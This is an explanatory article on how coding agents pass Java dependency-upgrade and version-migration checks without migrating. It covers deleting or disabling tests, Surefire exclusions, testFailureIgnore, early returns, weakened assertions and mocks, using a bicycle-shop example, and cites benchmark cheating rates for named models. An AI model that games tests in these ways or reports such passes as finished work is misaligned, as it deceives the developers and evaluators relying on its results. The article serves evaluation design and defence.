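# How coding agents pass dependency-upgrade and version-migration checks without doing the migration

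## What a migration task asks for and what a passing build shows

Most software includes a good deal of code from libraries, which its own developers did not write. Each library a project uses is called a dependency. New versions of libraries and programming languages keep coming out, and developers eventually have to upgrade, either to get security fixes or because support for the old version ends. A migration task is to move a working repository (a project's folder of code, tests and settings) to a newer version of a library, language or platform without changing what the software does.

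A project lists its dependencies in a build file. In Java projects built with Maven, this file is `pom.xml`, which also sets the language version and the options for running tests. An upgrade may start as a one-line edit to that file. A typical example is *fix(deps): bump com.google.code.gson:gson from 2.13.2 to 2.14.0*, a change proposed by Dependabot, a bot that watches for new releases. Gson is Google's library for converting Java objects to and from JSON. If the new version is incompatible with the code that calls it, somebody has to change that code too.

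To check whether a project's code still works after an upgrade, developers run its test suite, a collection of small programs that call the code and compare each result with an expected one. On a Maven project, the compile-and-test check is the command `mvn clean verify`, which compiles the source, runs the tests and packages the result. It succeeds only if every step does.

Developers increasingly give upgrades to coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, edit them and run commands in a loop until it stops or hits a limit. An evaluator then runs the check on the resulting repository and records 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The agent's success rate is the average over many repositories. The 1 or 0 can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. The result depends only on what the check observes, even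 if the agent worked for an hour or more.

Much of the evidence on how agents handle this work comes from four benchmarks. *MigrationBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 5,102 open-source repositories for migration from Java 8 to Java 17 or 21. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) uses 228 Java projects that build on Java 8 but fail on Java 17, all with tests that run at least half of the code. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) presents DepBench, which has 203 library upgrades from real pull requests in five package ecosystems. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond version upgrades, with 20 tasks that replace a repository's whole language, framework, platform or build toolchain.

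### A small example

Suppose a bicycle-hire shop runs a small Java program. It has one module, `rentals`, and one library, Gson 2.10.1, and its build file sets the language version to Java 8. There are three tests:

- The fee test computes the price of a three-day hire and expects three times the daily rate.
- The customer test writes a customer's name and phone number to JSON and reads them back.
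- The due-date test writes a rental to JSON and expects exactly `{"bike":"B7","due":{"year":2024,"month":3,"day":1}}`.

All three pass on Java 8. The task is to move the program to Java 17 and Gson 2.14.0 without changing the JSON, because the shop's accounting program reads it.

On Java 17 the code still compiles, but the due-date test fails. Gson 2.10.1 has no built-in rule for Java's date class, `LocalDate`. Google's troubleshooting guide explains that Gson then falls back on reflection, which lets running code access another class's private fields. Java 8 allowed this. *JEP 403* (Buckley and Reinhold, 2021), the proposal behind the change in Java 17, removed the last general switch for permitting it on Java's own internals. The attempt now throws an `InaccessibleObjectException`, and the tutorial *Gson supports Java 8 date time types* reproduces the error with Gson 2.10.1 and `LocalDate`.

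The guide's fix is a type adapter, a short class that spells out how to convert one type. With Gson 2.14.0, the shop does not need to write one. According to Gson's release notes, that version includes adapters for the `java.time` classes and keeps the old JSON layout because other systems expect it. The real migration therefore takes two edits to `pom.xml`, one for the Java version and one for Gson. The three tests then pass unchanged.

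### The migration condition and the preservation condition

Hong and colleagues set two separate requirements for a migration. The migration condition requires that the new stack builds the delivered software and that the old stack is absent from the repository and from everything the build pulls in. The preservation condition requires that the software's observable behaviour equals that of the original. They write this second condition as O(R_S) = O(R_A), where R_A is the original repository, R_S is the agent's submission, and O(R) is the externally observable behaviour of the program R builds, including its output and exit status, the functions it exports, and its answers to web requests.

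You can check the migration condition by reading the repository and listing what the build compiles. For the bicycle shop, the build must target Java 17 and load Gson 2.14.0, with no copy of 2.10.1 left over. The preservation condition applies to the running program and covers the shop's fees, customer records and JSON.

Strict equality suits Hong and colleagues' tasks, where the program's behaviour is not supposed to change. It is too strict for library upgrades, because a new version may change behaviour deliberately. Gson 2.14.0 rejects some JSON texts with a duplicate key that earlier versions accepted, and a migration that restored the old behaviour would undo a bug fix. One of Luo and colleagues' tasks upgrades the graph-query engine inside the database ArcadeDB, and the new version raises an error when one is added to the largest 64-bit integer. Two agents mistakenly patched the repository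 to keep the old result, and both failed. The workable rule is to preserve everything except what the new version is meant to change, which requires reading the release notes.

### Why an untouched repository gets full marks

In bug fixing, tests can show that an agent did some work. SWE-bench, the benchmark that established this approach, pairs a real repository and a reported bug with a test that fails before the fix and passes after it, so an agent that does nothing scores zero.

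A migration starts with no failing test, and the tests should still pass when it ends. MigrationBench (Liu et al.) requires every repository to pass its checks on Java 8 before the agent begins, because the benchmark is not about fixing bugs.

Hong and colleagues give a short proof of this. Let T be any test suite whose expected answers come from running the original repository, R_A, and let rate(R; T) be the share of T that a repository R passes. R_A gives its own answers, so rate(R_A; T) = 1 for every such T. An agent that submits the repository unchanged (R_S = R_A) therefore scores 100% while meeting no part of the migration condition.

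Adding tests to T does not help show that the program was migrated, because the original program already passes every added test. If the bicycle shop recorded a thousand more tests on Java 8, the untouched program would pass all 1,003, barring flaky tests, which pass or fail at random. The extra tests are still worth having because they make it harder to break the program unnoticed, but they are evidence only about whether its behavior was preserved.

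An agent can pass the checks without doing the migration even when it isn't trying to cheat. Hong and colleagues point out that a repository handed back unchanged "circumvents no check" and earns its marks under the rules as written. In 30 of the 520 runs on SWE Refactor Bench, agents delivered unmigrated work that passed every check.

The proof holds only under two conditions. First, the expected answers must come from the original, so the proof doesn't cover tests written for behaviour that only the new version shows, such as those DepBench uses. Second, the original must still run during grading as it did when the answers were recorded, which an evaluator can prevent.

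### When the environment forces the new version

Liu and colleagues define a function f(R, L, v), which is true if repository R passes the verifying commands v under language version L. The untouched-repository argument shows only that f is true for the original repository under Java 8, not under Java 17. If the grading machine has only Java 17 installed, the grade depends on f under Java 17. For the bicycle shop, that value is false because the build fails when the due-date test fails, even though two tests pass.

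In two studies, forcing the newer version broke fewer than half of the repositories. May and colleagues found 6,554 popular Java projects that built and passed their tests on Java 8, and 73% of them (all but 1,746) also built on Java 17 with no changes. In *TimeMachine-bench*, Fujii, Morishita and colleagues (2026) ran old Python code against newer libraries, using a package index that hides every release after a chosen date. Among repositories that had passed in their original environment, 36.8% had at least one failing test with the libraries of July 2025.

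For most repositories, an agent can pass without changing anything, even on a machine with the new version. Some of those passes are fair, since a project whose maintainers have already prepared it for Java 17 needs little or no further work. May and colleagues exclude every project that already passes on the new version, so an unchanged repository fails every FreshBrew task.

An agent that starts from a broken build has to change something, and the easiest change may be one that silences the failure. May and colleagues list deleting the failing tests, removing the troublesome module and changing build settings to suppress errors. They call this reward hacking, which means satisfying a simple measure without solving the task behind it. Fujii and colleagues consider downgrading the packages the most straightforward way to get the tests to pass, although it defeats the purpose of migrating.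 A new version is therefore forced only if the agent cannot change it back. The instructions may not discourage any of this. Liu and colleagues' basic agent works under the prompt "When `mvn clean verify` succeeds, you can conclude the task." Deleting the bicycle shop's due-date test would meet that condition, because the two remaining tests pass.

### Shortcuts, unfinished migrations and acceptable workarounds

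A shortcut is a change that makes the checks pass even though the migration did not happen or behaviour was lost. Hong and colleagues give two clear examples from rewrites of C code in Rust. In one, the "new" file is the old C code with a different file suffix. In the other, a thin Rust wrapper forwards every call to the original C. Both pass every behavioural test.

An agent that tries to do the migration but doesn't finish can leave similar traces, with old and new code side by side. In one DepBench task, the new version of a GitLab client library widens its identifiers from `int` to `int64`. Two agents updated the code that wraps the client but missed a helper function further on that still converted the identifiers back to `int`. They stopped too early, but nothing in Luo and colleagues' account suggests they were trying to fool anyone.

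Experienced maintainers also make some changes that look evasive. Java 17 still has a launch option, `--add-opens`, that reopens one named package to reflection. OpenJDK's *JDK 8267055*, the release note for the change, points to it for code that must use Java's internals. One team hit the same failure as the bicycle shop in an analytics client that didn't let them register a type adapter. In a GitHub issue, they asked for a proper fix and said they were running with `--add-opens java.base/java.time=ALL-UNNAMED` in the meantime. The issue tracker for Gerrit, a code-review tool, offers a similar setting as a "workaround for now".

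A crude check for old Java versions would flag Gson as suspicious. Google's *gson-parent* (2026), the build file for version 2.14.0, requires Java 17 to 21 to run the build but compiles the library's main code for Java 8, so that programs on Java 8 can keep using it. In another repository, the same "8" could mean that an agent never did the upgrade.

All of these can happen with the bicycle shop. Each row below assumes grading on Java 17 and the full task of upgrading both Java and Gson.

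| What the agent leaves behind | Tests passing | New versions in use | Behaviour kept | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java 17, Gson 2.14.0 | 3 of 3 | Both | Yes | Completed migration |
| Java 17, old Gson, due-date test deleted | 2 of 2 | Java only | No, writing a rental crashes | Shortcut |
| Java 17, old Gson, hand-written date adapter | 3 of 3 | Java only | Yes | Unfinished migration |
| Gson 2.14.0, build target left at Java 8 | 3 of 3 | Gson only | Yes | Unfinished migration or shortcut |
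| Java 17, old Gson, `--add-opens` in tests and at launch | 3 of 3 | Java only | Yes | Workaround; acceptable if the task were Java alone |
| Java 17, old Gson, `--add-opens` in test settings only | 3 of 3 | Java only | No, writing a rental crashes | Shortcut or oversight |

All six builds pass. The last two rows differ only in where the agent put one flag, and to tell them apart a reviewer has to know how the shop starts its program outside the tests. Whether the fifth row is acceptable depends on the wording of the task.

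Sorting such cases is hard even with far more evidence than the diff (the list of changed lines). Luo and colleagues had two language models label all 1,262 failed runs on DepBench, using the full record of each run, the agent's final patch and the developers' own repair. The two models' agreement was moderate at best, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the resulting counts are rough. After a third model settled the disagreements, 460 runs were labelled "incomplete migration", 154 "no upgrade attempted" and 71 "test tampering", and a run could have more than one label. These counts leave out shortcuts that worked, because the models labelled only failed runs.

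An unfinished migration that passes gets the same score as a shortcut that passes, but the two call for different remedies. An agent that stops too early may do better with guidance. When Luo and colleagues gave their best configuration a short written procedure for finding every affected piece of code and confirming the installed version, it solved 115 of the 203 tasks, up from 100. When an agent deletes the due-date test, the remedy is to fix the check.

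## Deleting, skipping and excluding tests

An agent that can't get a test to pass can stop the test from running, or stop its result from mattering. Take the bicycle shop again, and suppose the agent has moved the program to Java 17 but left Gson at 2.10.1, so the due-date test fails. Maven runs tests through a plugin called Surefire, which prints totals at the end:

`Tests run: 3, Failures: 0, Errors: 1, Skipped: 0`

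Apache Maven's *Surefire Report* distinguishes failures from errors below its totals. A failure means that one of the test's assertions was false, while an error means that the test threw an unanticipated exception. The due-date test throws one, so it counts as an error. Maven prints `BUILD FAILURE` and the agent scores 0.

### From deleting a file to returning early

The crudest way to pass the check is to delete the file that holds the due-date test. Surefire then prints `Tests run: 2, Failures: 0, Errors: 0, Skipped: 0` and the build succeeds. The output doesn't show that a test is missing, so a reviewer has to remember that there used to be three. Commenting out the test has the same effect, as does removing its `@Test` annotation, which the testing library JUnit uses to recognise test methods.

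An agent can also leave the test in place and add a second annotation, `@Disabled` in JUnit 5 or `@Ignore` in JUnit 4. JUnit then skips the test, and the totals become `Tests run: 3, Failures: 0, Errors: 0, Skipped: 1`. The "3" is misleading because Surefire includes skipped tests in its total, and only two tests ran. Figures that Apache Maven publishes for part of its own code show the same counting. One package has two tests, one of them skipped, and a success rate of 50%.

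The agent can also leave the test files alone and edit `pom.xml`. Surefire accepts a list of tests to exclude. If the due-date test is on that list, the totals are the same as after a deletion, with two tests run, no errors and none skipped. A reviewer who checks only the test directory will find no change. The broader `skipTests` setting turns off every test in the project. Maven then prints a notice that it skipped the tests, and gives no totals.

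Another setting, `testFailureIgnore`, lets all three tests run but makes Maven continue the build even if some fail. The totals still show `Errors: 1`, a few lines above `BUILD SUCCESS`. Teams have legitimate uses for this, such as collecting every failure in a large project before stopping. But if an agent's grade depends on whether the build succeeds, the setting raises its score from 0 to 1 without fixing the error.

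The subtlest route is a condition inside the test that ends it early on the new version. JUnit offers a respectable way to write one, called an assumption: if the assumed condition is false, JUnit stops the test and reports it as skipped. Maintainers use assumptions, and ready-made annotations such as `@DisabledOnJre`, for tests that make sense only on certain Java versions. But an agent can also write an ordinary `return`:

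`if (Runtime.version().feature() >= 17) return;`

JUnit counts any test that finishes without throwing an exception as a pass. With this line at the top of the due-date test, the totals are `Tests run: 3, Failures: 0, Errors: 0, Skipped: 0`, the same as after a completed migration, but the shop's program still crashes when it writes a rental.

### DaisyDiff and native-lib-loader

Two runs on FreshBrew show agents taking the less obvious routes. May and colleagues present both as case studies in reward hacking.

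In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to move DaisyDiff, a library for comparing HTML documents, to Java 17. Eventually only two unit tests were failing, both because of incompatibilities with the new environment. The agent edited `pom.xml` so that Surefire excluded those two tests by name, instead of fixing the incompatibilities. The test code stayed in the repository.

In the second run, GPT-4.1 received native-lib-loader, a library that helps Java programs load code compiled for a particular operating system. One of the library's main tests, `NativeLoaderTest`, needed to add a JAR file (a packaged Java library) while the program was running. To do this, it used reflection to call a protected method on Java's application class loader, the component that finds and loads a program's classes. This required the loader to be a `URLClassLoader`, which it was in Java 8, although the Java specification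 didn't guarantee it. Since Java 9, the loader has been a different, internal type, so the call fails.

The agent wrapped the failing call in a condition and added logic that silently skipped the test on modern Java. The build passed, but nothing checked the production code that the test used to exercise.

This second case is harder to judge because the fault was in the test's setup, and the library may have worked on Java 17. A genuine migration would also have had to edit the test, for instance to create a new `URLClassLoader` for the JAR instead of reusing Java's own. A ban on editing test files would therefore have blocked the correct fix too. The agent's mistake was to give up the evidence that the library works.

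May and colleagues' prompt included the sentence "You cannot delete or comment-out tests." Neither agent did, but one excluded tests and the other made a test skip itself, and neither method was mentioned in the prompt. According to the prompt, the agents would be judged on a clean run of Maven's verify command. Two cases can't establish whether the ban pushed the agents from crude methods to subtle ones, and May and colleagues used one fixed prompt throughout, so there is no run without the ban to compare with. The cases do show that a rule listing forbidden actions still allows the ones it doesn't list. A wording such as "every test that ran before must still run and pass" would have ruled out both methods.

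May and colleagues don't report how many of their runs excluded or skipped tests. The closest figure to a rate is DepBench's count of test tampering, which covers only failed runs.

### MigrationBench's three checks

MigrationBench adds two rules about tests to the compile-and-test check. According to the project's README, as reproduced by the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, the evaluator takes a repository's GitHub address and a diff of the agent's edits. It can therefore compare the original repository with the result.

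It starts with the full Maven build, `mvn clean verify`, on Java 17. The word `clean` deletes files left over from earlier builds. Besides the unit tests, the build runs any integration tests, which exercise several parts of the program together. (A separate check on the compiled classes is there to catch builds that still target Java 8.)

The evaluator then compares test names. It parses the Java files in `src/test` from before and after the migration into abstract syntax trees, which represent code by its grammatical structure, and extracts the test classes and the methods marked `@Test`. If the two lists of method names don't match, the migration fails. Parsing catches commented-out tests, which are missing from the tree but would still turn up in a text search.

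The last rule is that the number of test cases Maven reports may not fall. Liu and colleagues added it because reading source files can't show what happens at run time. If an agent excludes a test in `pom.xml`, the file remains in place with all its method names, but Maven doesn't run it.

Each rule catches cases the other misses. In the DaisyDiff run, the names would have matched and the count would have dropped, so only the count rule would have caught the agent. If the bicycle shop's agent deleted the due-date test and added one that checks whether 1 equals 1, the count would stay at three, and only the name rule would catch the swap.

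Under the name rule, an agent that renames a test for a good reason, or merges two tests into one, fails even if the migration is otherwise perfect. If "match" means exact equality, an agent that adds a useful new test fails as well. The count rule seems less likely to reject good work, and it also catches builds that skip tests by accident. Old versions of Surefire can't run JUnit 5 tests, so an agent that upgrades JUnit but forgets Surefire may get a successful build in which no tests ran.

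### Do skipped tests count as executed?

Whether the count rule catches a disabled test depends on which number the evaluator uses. According to the dataset's card, Hugging Face's *migration bench java full*, the benchmark runs Maven's `test` command, finds the `[INFO] Results:` heading in the output, and takes the number from the `[INFO] Tests run:` line below it. That number is Surefire's total, which includes skipped tests.

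So a disabled test very probably counts as executed. The evaluator could subtract the "Skipped" figure on the same line, but neither the card nor Liu and colleagues' paper describes this step.

The name rule doesn't make up for this. Liu and colleagues list disabled tests among the things it should prevent, and it works if the agent disables a test by removing `@Test`. But an agent can add `@Disabled` and leave both `@Test` and the method's name unchanged. As the paper describes them, neither rule catches this, which is the usual way to disable a JUnit test.

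Telling Maven to ignore test failures may get past all three checks. The test names don't change, and neither does the count, because every test still runs. The remaining check is that the build succeeds, which Liu and colleagues define as completing "without any build or test errors". An evaluator that reads the test totals would find `Errors: 1` and reject the build, but one that relies on Maven's final status would find `BUILD SUCCESS` and accept it. The documentation doesn't specify which the evaluator uses.

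The table applies the two test rules to the bicycle shop. Maven prints `BUILD SUCCESS` in every row.

| What the agent does to the due-date test | Tests run | Errors | Skipped | Name rule | Count rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes it or comments it out | 2 | 0 | 0 | Catches it | Catches it |
| Replaces it with a trivial test | 3 | 0 | 0 | Catches it | Misses it |
| Adds `@Disabled` | 3 | 0 | 1 | Misses it | Misses it, if skipped tests count |
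| Excludes it in `pom.xml` | 2 | 0 | 0 | Misses it | Catches it |
| Turns off all tests in `pom.xml` | No totals | No totals | No totals | Misses it | Catches it |
| Makes Maven ignore failures | 3 | 1 | 0 | Misses it | Misses it |
| Adds an assumption that is false on Java 17 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Misses it | Misses it, if skipped tests count |
| Adds an early `return` on Java 17 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Misses it | Misses it |

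The early `return` is the only technique in the table that both rules miss and that leaves the totals looking normal. `NativeLoaderTest` kept its name, and Surefire would have counted it whether the agent used an assumption or a plain `return`, so MigrationBench would probably have accepted that run.

Maven's output already contains the evidence needed to catch the other rows that get past the check. Surefire writes a result for each test as well as the totals. An evaluator could list the tests that passed on Java 8 and require each to pass on Java 17, counting skipped or missing tests as failures. This would catch the disabled test, the excluded test, the ignored failure and the false assumption. The evaluator would still need to allow for tests that are removed for a legitimate reason, such as a test for a feature that the new version drops.

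It wouldn't catch the early `return`, because that test does pass. Somebody has to read the edit, run a test the agent couldn't change, or measure which production code the tests still reach. FreshBrew takes the last approach and fails any migration that lowers line coverage by more than five percentage points.

May and colleagues write that MigrationBench lacks the safeguards needed to prevent reward hacking, and Liu and colleagues call FreshBrew's evaluation less comprehensive than their own. Both criticisms are fair for silenced tests, because each benchmark's rule can catch cases the other misses. The count rule would catch the exclusion of a single small test that hardly affects coverage. The coverage rule can catch a test that skips itself, if that test was the only one reaching a substantial part of the code. An evaluator could use both rules.

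### Repositories where the rules have little to compare

The rules also depend on a usable record of the original tests, and for many repositories that record is incomplete. The dataset's table on Hugging Face gives a test count for each repository, or a code of -2 or -1 where Maven's output lacked the expected lines. Of the first 100 repositories listed, 26 have one of these codes and three have a count of zero. The smaller dataset that Liu and colleagues used for their main experiments, *migration bench java selected* on Hugging Face, also has counts of -2.

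If the evaluator uses the stored -2 as its baseline, those repositories can't fail the rule, because no later count can be lower. If it recounts the tests, it may run into the same problem. Liu and colleagues think the usual cause is that Maven's central library server limits how much a user can download, which cuts some test runs short. Another possible cause is that a project's maintainers had already turned off its tests, which leaves no totals to read.

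The name rule may have a similar gap. Large Maven projects consist of several modules, each normally with its own `src/test` directory, but the dataset's column for test files appears to cover only the one at the top of the repository. Adobe's `aem-core-cif-components`, for example, has 22 modules and 779 test cases but is listed with zero test files. Of the 21 multi-module repositories among the first 100, 18 are listed with no test files but at least one test case. Liu and colleagues describe the name comparison as covering "the dedicated `src/test` directory", in the singular. If the evaluator also checks only the top-level directory, it compares two empty lists for these repositories, which always match. An agent could then replace a test in one module with a trivial one and pass.

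Many projects also have very few tests. The median repository in the full dataset has two test cases, and the median in the 300-repository subset has 8.5. In a repository with two tests, deleting or skipping one halves the number of tests the build runs.

### How much an agent stands to gain

An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much an agent can gain by skipping tests. Their basic agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, had one attempt at each of the 300 repositories in the smaller dataset. It succeeded on 215 of them (71.67%) under the minimal criteria, which are the full build, the check on compiled classes and the two test rules. They then changed the build command to `mvn clean compile`, which runs no tests, and measured success without the two test rules. Success rose to 293 repositories (97.67%).

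The difference is 26 percentage points, or 78 repositories. The agent failed 85 repositories under the full criteria, and compile-only grading would have passed about 78 of them. (The paper doesn't specify whether the two scores come from the same runs, so this is approximate.) The main code almost always compiled, and in most of the failures the agent could have received full marks if the tests had not counted. A single line in `pom.xml` can come close to having that effect.

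FreshBrew's results support the same conclusion. For migrations to Java 17, the share of projects that compiled was 15 to 42 percentage points higher than the share that passed their tests, depending on the model.

The 26-point gap is roughly the most an agent could gain by silencing tests without anyone noticing. It doesn't measure how often agents tried to do so. The gap includes agents that worked honestly on a failing test until they ran out of turns, as well as agents that deleted the test and were caught by the name rule. Liu and colleagues don't break down the failures, so the published scores don't distinguish between these cases.

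Failing tests did not cause all 78 failures. The count also includes any repository whose tests no longer compile against a new library, because `mvn clean compile` stops before Maven compiles the test code. It also includes any project that fails at packaging or in integration tests, or that broke the name rule through a harmless renaming.

The 97.67% figure is not a reliable measure of the agent's ability, because some of those 78 repositories probably have faults that only a running test would reveal. The bicycle shop's half-migrated program, for example, compiles but crashes on the first rental.

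The 71.67% could be too high. If the rules work as described, it includes any run in which the agent disabled a test or made one return early, which the basic agent's prompt did not forbid. Liu and colleagues have released the trajectories of all these runs, so it should be possible to check, starting with a search of the 215 successful diffs for `@Disabled`, `testFailureIgnore` and new version conditions in test files.

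## Weakening assertions, and telling this from necessary test changes

A test can run from its first line to its last and still check almost nothing. What matters is the assertion, the line that compares the program's result with the expected one. In the bicycle shop's due-date test it is the last line of the method:

```java
@Test
void writesDueDate() {
    Rental rental = new Rental("B7", LocalDate.of(2024, 3, 1));
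    String expected = "{\"bike\":\"B7\",\"due\":{\"year\":2024,\"month\":3,\"day\":1}}";
    assertEquals(expected, gson.toJson(rental));
}
```

Suppose an agent moves the program to Java 17 and cures the crash with a type adapter that writes the date as `"2024-03-01"`. That is a sensible format, but the shop's accounting program can't read it. The test now fails because the JSON is different. The agent could fix the adapter, or it could loosen the comparison:

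```java
assertTrue(gson.toJson(rental).contains("2024"));
```

Any JSON that mentions the year passes. The agent could also keep the exact comparison and copy the new output into the expected value:

```java
String expected = "{\"bike\":\"B7\",\"due\":\"2024-03-01\"}";
```

This test is as strict as before, but it now passes only if the bug is present. Many projects keep expected outputs in separate files, known as snapshots or golden files. Some test tools can rewrite all of these files with one command, so an agent can change hundreds of expected outputs without opening a test.

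Now suppose the agent wrote no adapter and left Gson at 2.10.1, so the program still crashes. It can swallow the exception:

```java
try {
    assertEquals(expected, gson.toJson(rental));
} catch (RuntimeException e) {
    // Java 17 restricts reflection
}
```

In this case, the program always crashes before it reaches the comparison. The change is easy to misread as harmless because JUnit reports a wrong value with a different type of error, which the `catch` doesn't cover, so the comparison seems intact.

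The agent can also replace the library with a mock, a stand-in object that returns whatever the test tells it to return. With Mockito, a common Java mocking library, that takes two extra lines:

```java
Gson gson = mock(Gson.class);
when(gson.toJson(rental)).thenReturn(expected);
assertEquals(expected, gson.toJson(rental));
```

The test compares the expected value with itself, and no version of Gson runs. Mocks also have ordinary uses, such as testing a payment form without charging a card. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' test commits add mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits, but it did not count how many of those mocks replaced a library being upgraded.

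After any of the four edits, the method keeps its name and its `@Test` annotation, and Maven prints `Tests run: 3, Failures: 0, Errors: 0, Skipped: 0`. The edited test therefore satisfies MigrationBench's name rule and count rule. It would also satisfy a rule that every test that passed on Java 8 must pass on Java 17. FreshBrew's limit on lost coverage does little to catch these edits either, because the loosened test runs the same production code as the original, and line coverage records which lines ran, not whether the test checked the result.

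*The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls such edits "test-oracle tampering". The oracle is whatever determines whether an output is correct, including assertions, snapshots and fixtures (the fixed data that tests use).

### How often agents do this outside migration

DepBench's count of test tampering doesn't separate weakened tests from bypassed ones. The figures below come from bug fixing, programming puzzles and other agent work.

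In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built tasks that an agent can't pass honestly. They took 103 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In the one-off version, a test that expected f(2) to equal 4 might expect 5 instead. In the conflicting version, the tests require both 4 and 5. Under the instructions, the agent must follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test is wrong. An agent that passes has therefore broken the instructions, so Zhong and colleagues treat the pass rate as a cheating rate.

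GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 on 48% and o3 on 39%. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles, but it had no file-editing tools there.

Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 classify the successful cheats on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests (more than 79% of cases), while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. In one run, GPT-5 wrapped an error code in a class whose equality method returns true for any string, so one value could equal two different strings. This also loosens a comparison, but in the production code, where a reviewer checking only test edits won't see it.

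These numbers may be somewhat noisy, because a language model wrote the altered tests and some of them could be passed honestly. Zhong and colleagues removed 8.8% of the one-off SWE-bench alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because the original fix, or no change at all, passed them. A few faulty tasks may have survived that check, but not enough to explain a rate of 76%.

Agents cheat much less when an honest solution exists. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, used a language model to search the logs of its past evaluations, then had people confirm the successful cheats. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) reports that the agent passed by commenting out assertion checks in 0.2% of the SWE-bench logs. It gives this figure as a lower bound because the search can miss cases.

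For the 0.2% figure, CAISI's detailed write-up describes five such passes, all by o4-mini, in logs that cover 498 tasks per model. Some of the five may involve special logic for the tests instead of a removed check. The assertion in the write-up's worked example was in the library's own code, not in a test, and it failed when certain keys and values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates, but o4-mini removed the assertion instead.

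CAISI found that o4-mini edited test files on eight tasks, and that GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 each did so on one or two. The agents changed expected outputs, suppressed exceptions or skipped failing tests. None of these edits worked, because SWE-bench's scoring system restores the original test files before grading.

I would expect migration to fall somewhere between 0.2% and 76%.

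 An honest solution exists, but agents often fail to find it, as DepBench's results show. Nobody has measured the rate directly.

Results from 2026 vary so much between models and test designs that no single figure would be useful:

- *Reward Hacking*, a web summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a hack rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% with a prompt against hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.0% and 37.5%.
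- METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same setup.
- *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recorded no skipping of existing tests by any of eight models.
- Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports December results from the safety firm Gray Swan, ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 25 scenarios cover reward hacking in general, not just test edits.

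Low cheating rates on a recognisable test may understate how often a model cheats elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls these results very tentative.

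### Tests that have to change

One of the cheats in *ImpossibleBench* would have been good work in a migration. In a task on scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, the altered test required a copied class to be a different object from the original. The test was wrong, because copying a class in Python returns the same class. Claude Sonnet 3.7 fixed the reported bug, confirmed this behavior with a separate script, corrected the assertion by changing `is not` to `is`, and reported the change in its summary. The run counts as cheating because the model had been told to leave the tests alone.

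Maintainers often make corrections like this when they upgrade a library. Luo and colleagues classified the test changes in DepBench's 203 merged upgrades. In 142 of them (70%), developers corrected existing expectations, mocks, fixtures or snapshots to match the new version. They added tests in 60 upgrades and removed tests in 39, and these three groups can overlap. In a separate 47 upgrades, they changed only fixtures or test setup.

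Some tests have to change because they call the old interface. When the web-archiving tool js-wacz moved from version 8 to version 10 of glob, a library for finding files, its code had to call `globSync` instead of `glob.sync`. The test file also called `glob.sync` to work out how many files to expect. In AxonFramework, a Java framework, the upgrade moved validation code from the `javax` namespace to `jakarta`, so the tests had to use `jakarta` too.

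A migration can also require rewriting mocks. When the 29k project upgraded OpenAI's SDK from version 3 to version 4, the way a program creates the client and requests a chat completion changed, so the developers rebuilt the test's mock around the new client. A ban on new or altered mocks would have blocked this necessary change.

Other tests record behaviour that the new version changes on purpose. ArcadeDB's old overflow test expected a number, and the new one expects an exception. In create-typescript-app, a project generator, the expected package metadata changed from version 8 of the pnpm package manager to version 9. That edit looks just like copying `"2024-03-01"` into the bicycle shop's test. The documentation and the task distinguish a necessary change from a weakened assertion. The query engine's upgrade guide lists the overflow change, whereas Gson's release notes state that the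 old date layout is kept.

A rule that froze every test file would have rejected all 203 upgrades in the form their developers merged. If the rule allowed new tests, it would still reject at least the 142 upgrades with corrected expectations, and probably most of the 47 with changed fixtures. It would block the test edits needed for renamed calls, moved namespaces, rebuilt mocks and deliberate behaviour changes along with the shortcuts.

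The 70% does not apply to upgrades in general, because Luo and colleagues kept only upgrades that came with a test patch, and many routine upgrades need no test changes. Their classification also counts every test that developers changed, whether or not they had to change it. None of the four validation runs for each task combines the repaired code with the old tests, so some of the old tests might have passed.

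### Restoring the tests or comparing the assertions

Putting the original tests back before grading defeats all four edits to the due-date test. Zhong and colleagues tried this on their SWE-bench tasks. It worked especially well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but agents could still cheat by special-casing or redefining equality. Hiding the tests altogether brought cheating close to zero, but agents then did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored their performance.

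In a migration, some of the original tests may be out of date. This is a particular problem in Java because Maven compiles all of a module's tests before it runs any, so one old `javax` import can stop the whole suite. An evaluator who restores all the original tests may therefore learn nothing about the ones that are still valid.

A less strict option is to treat a failing original test as a reason to look closer. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, used such a screen. The agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as the tasks required, so an edit alone was not evidence of cheating. The screen checked for an assertion line missing from an existing test file, a new skip marker, or a repository that passed the agent's tests but failed the original ones.

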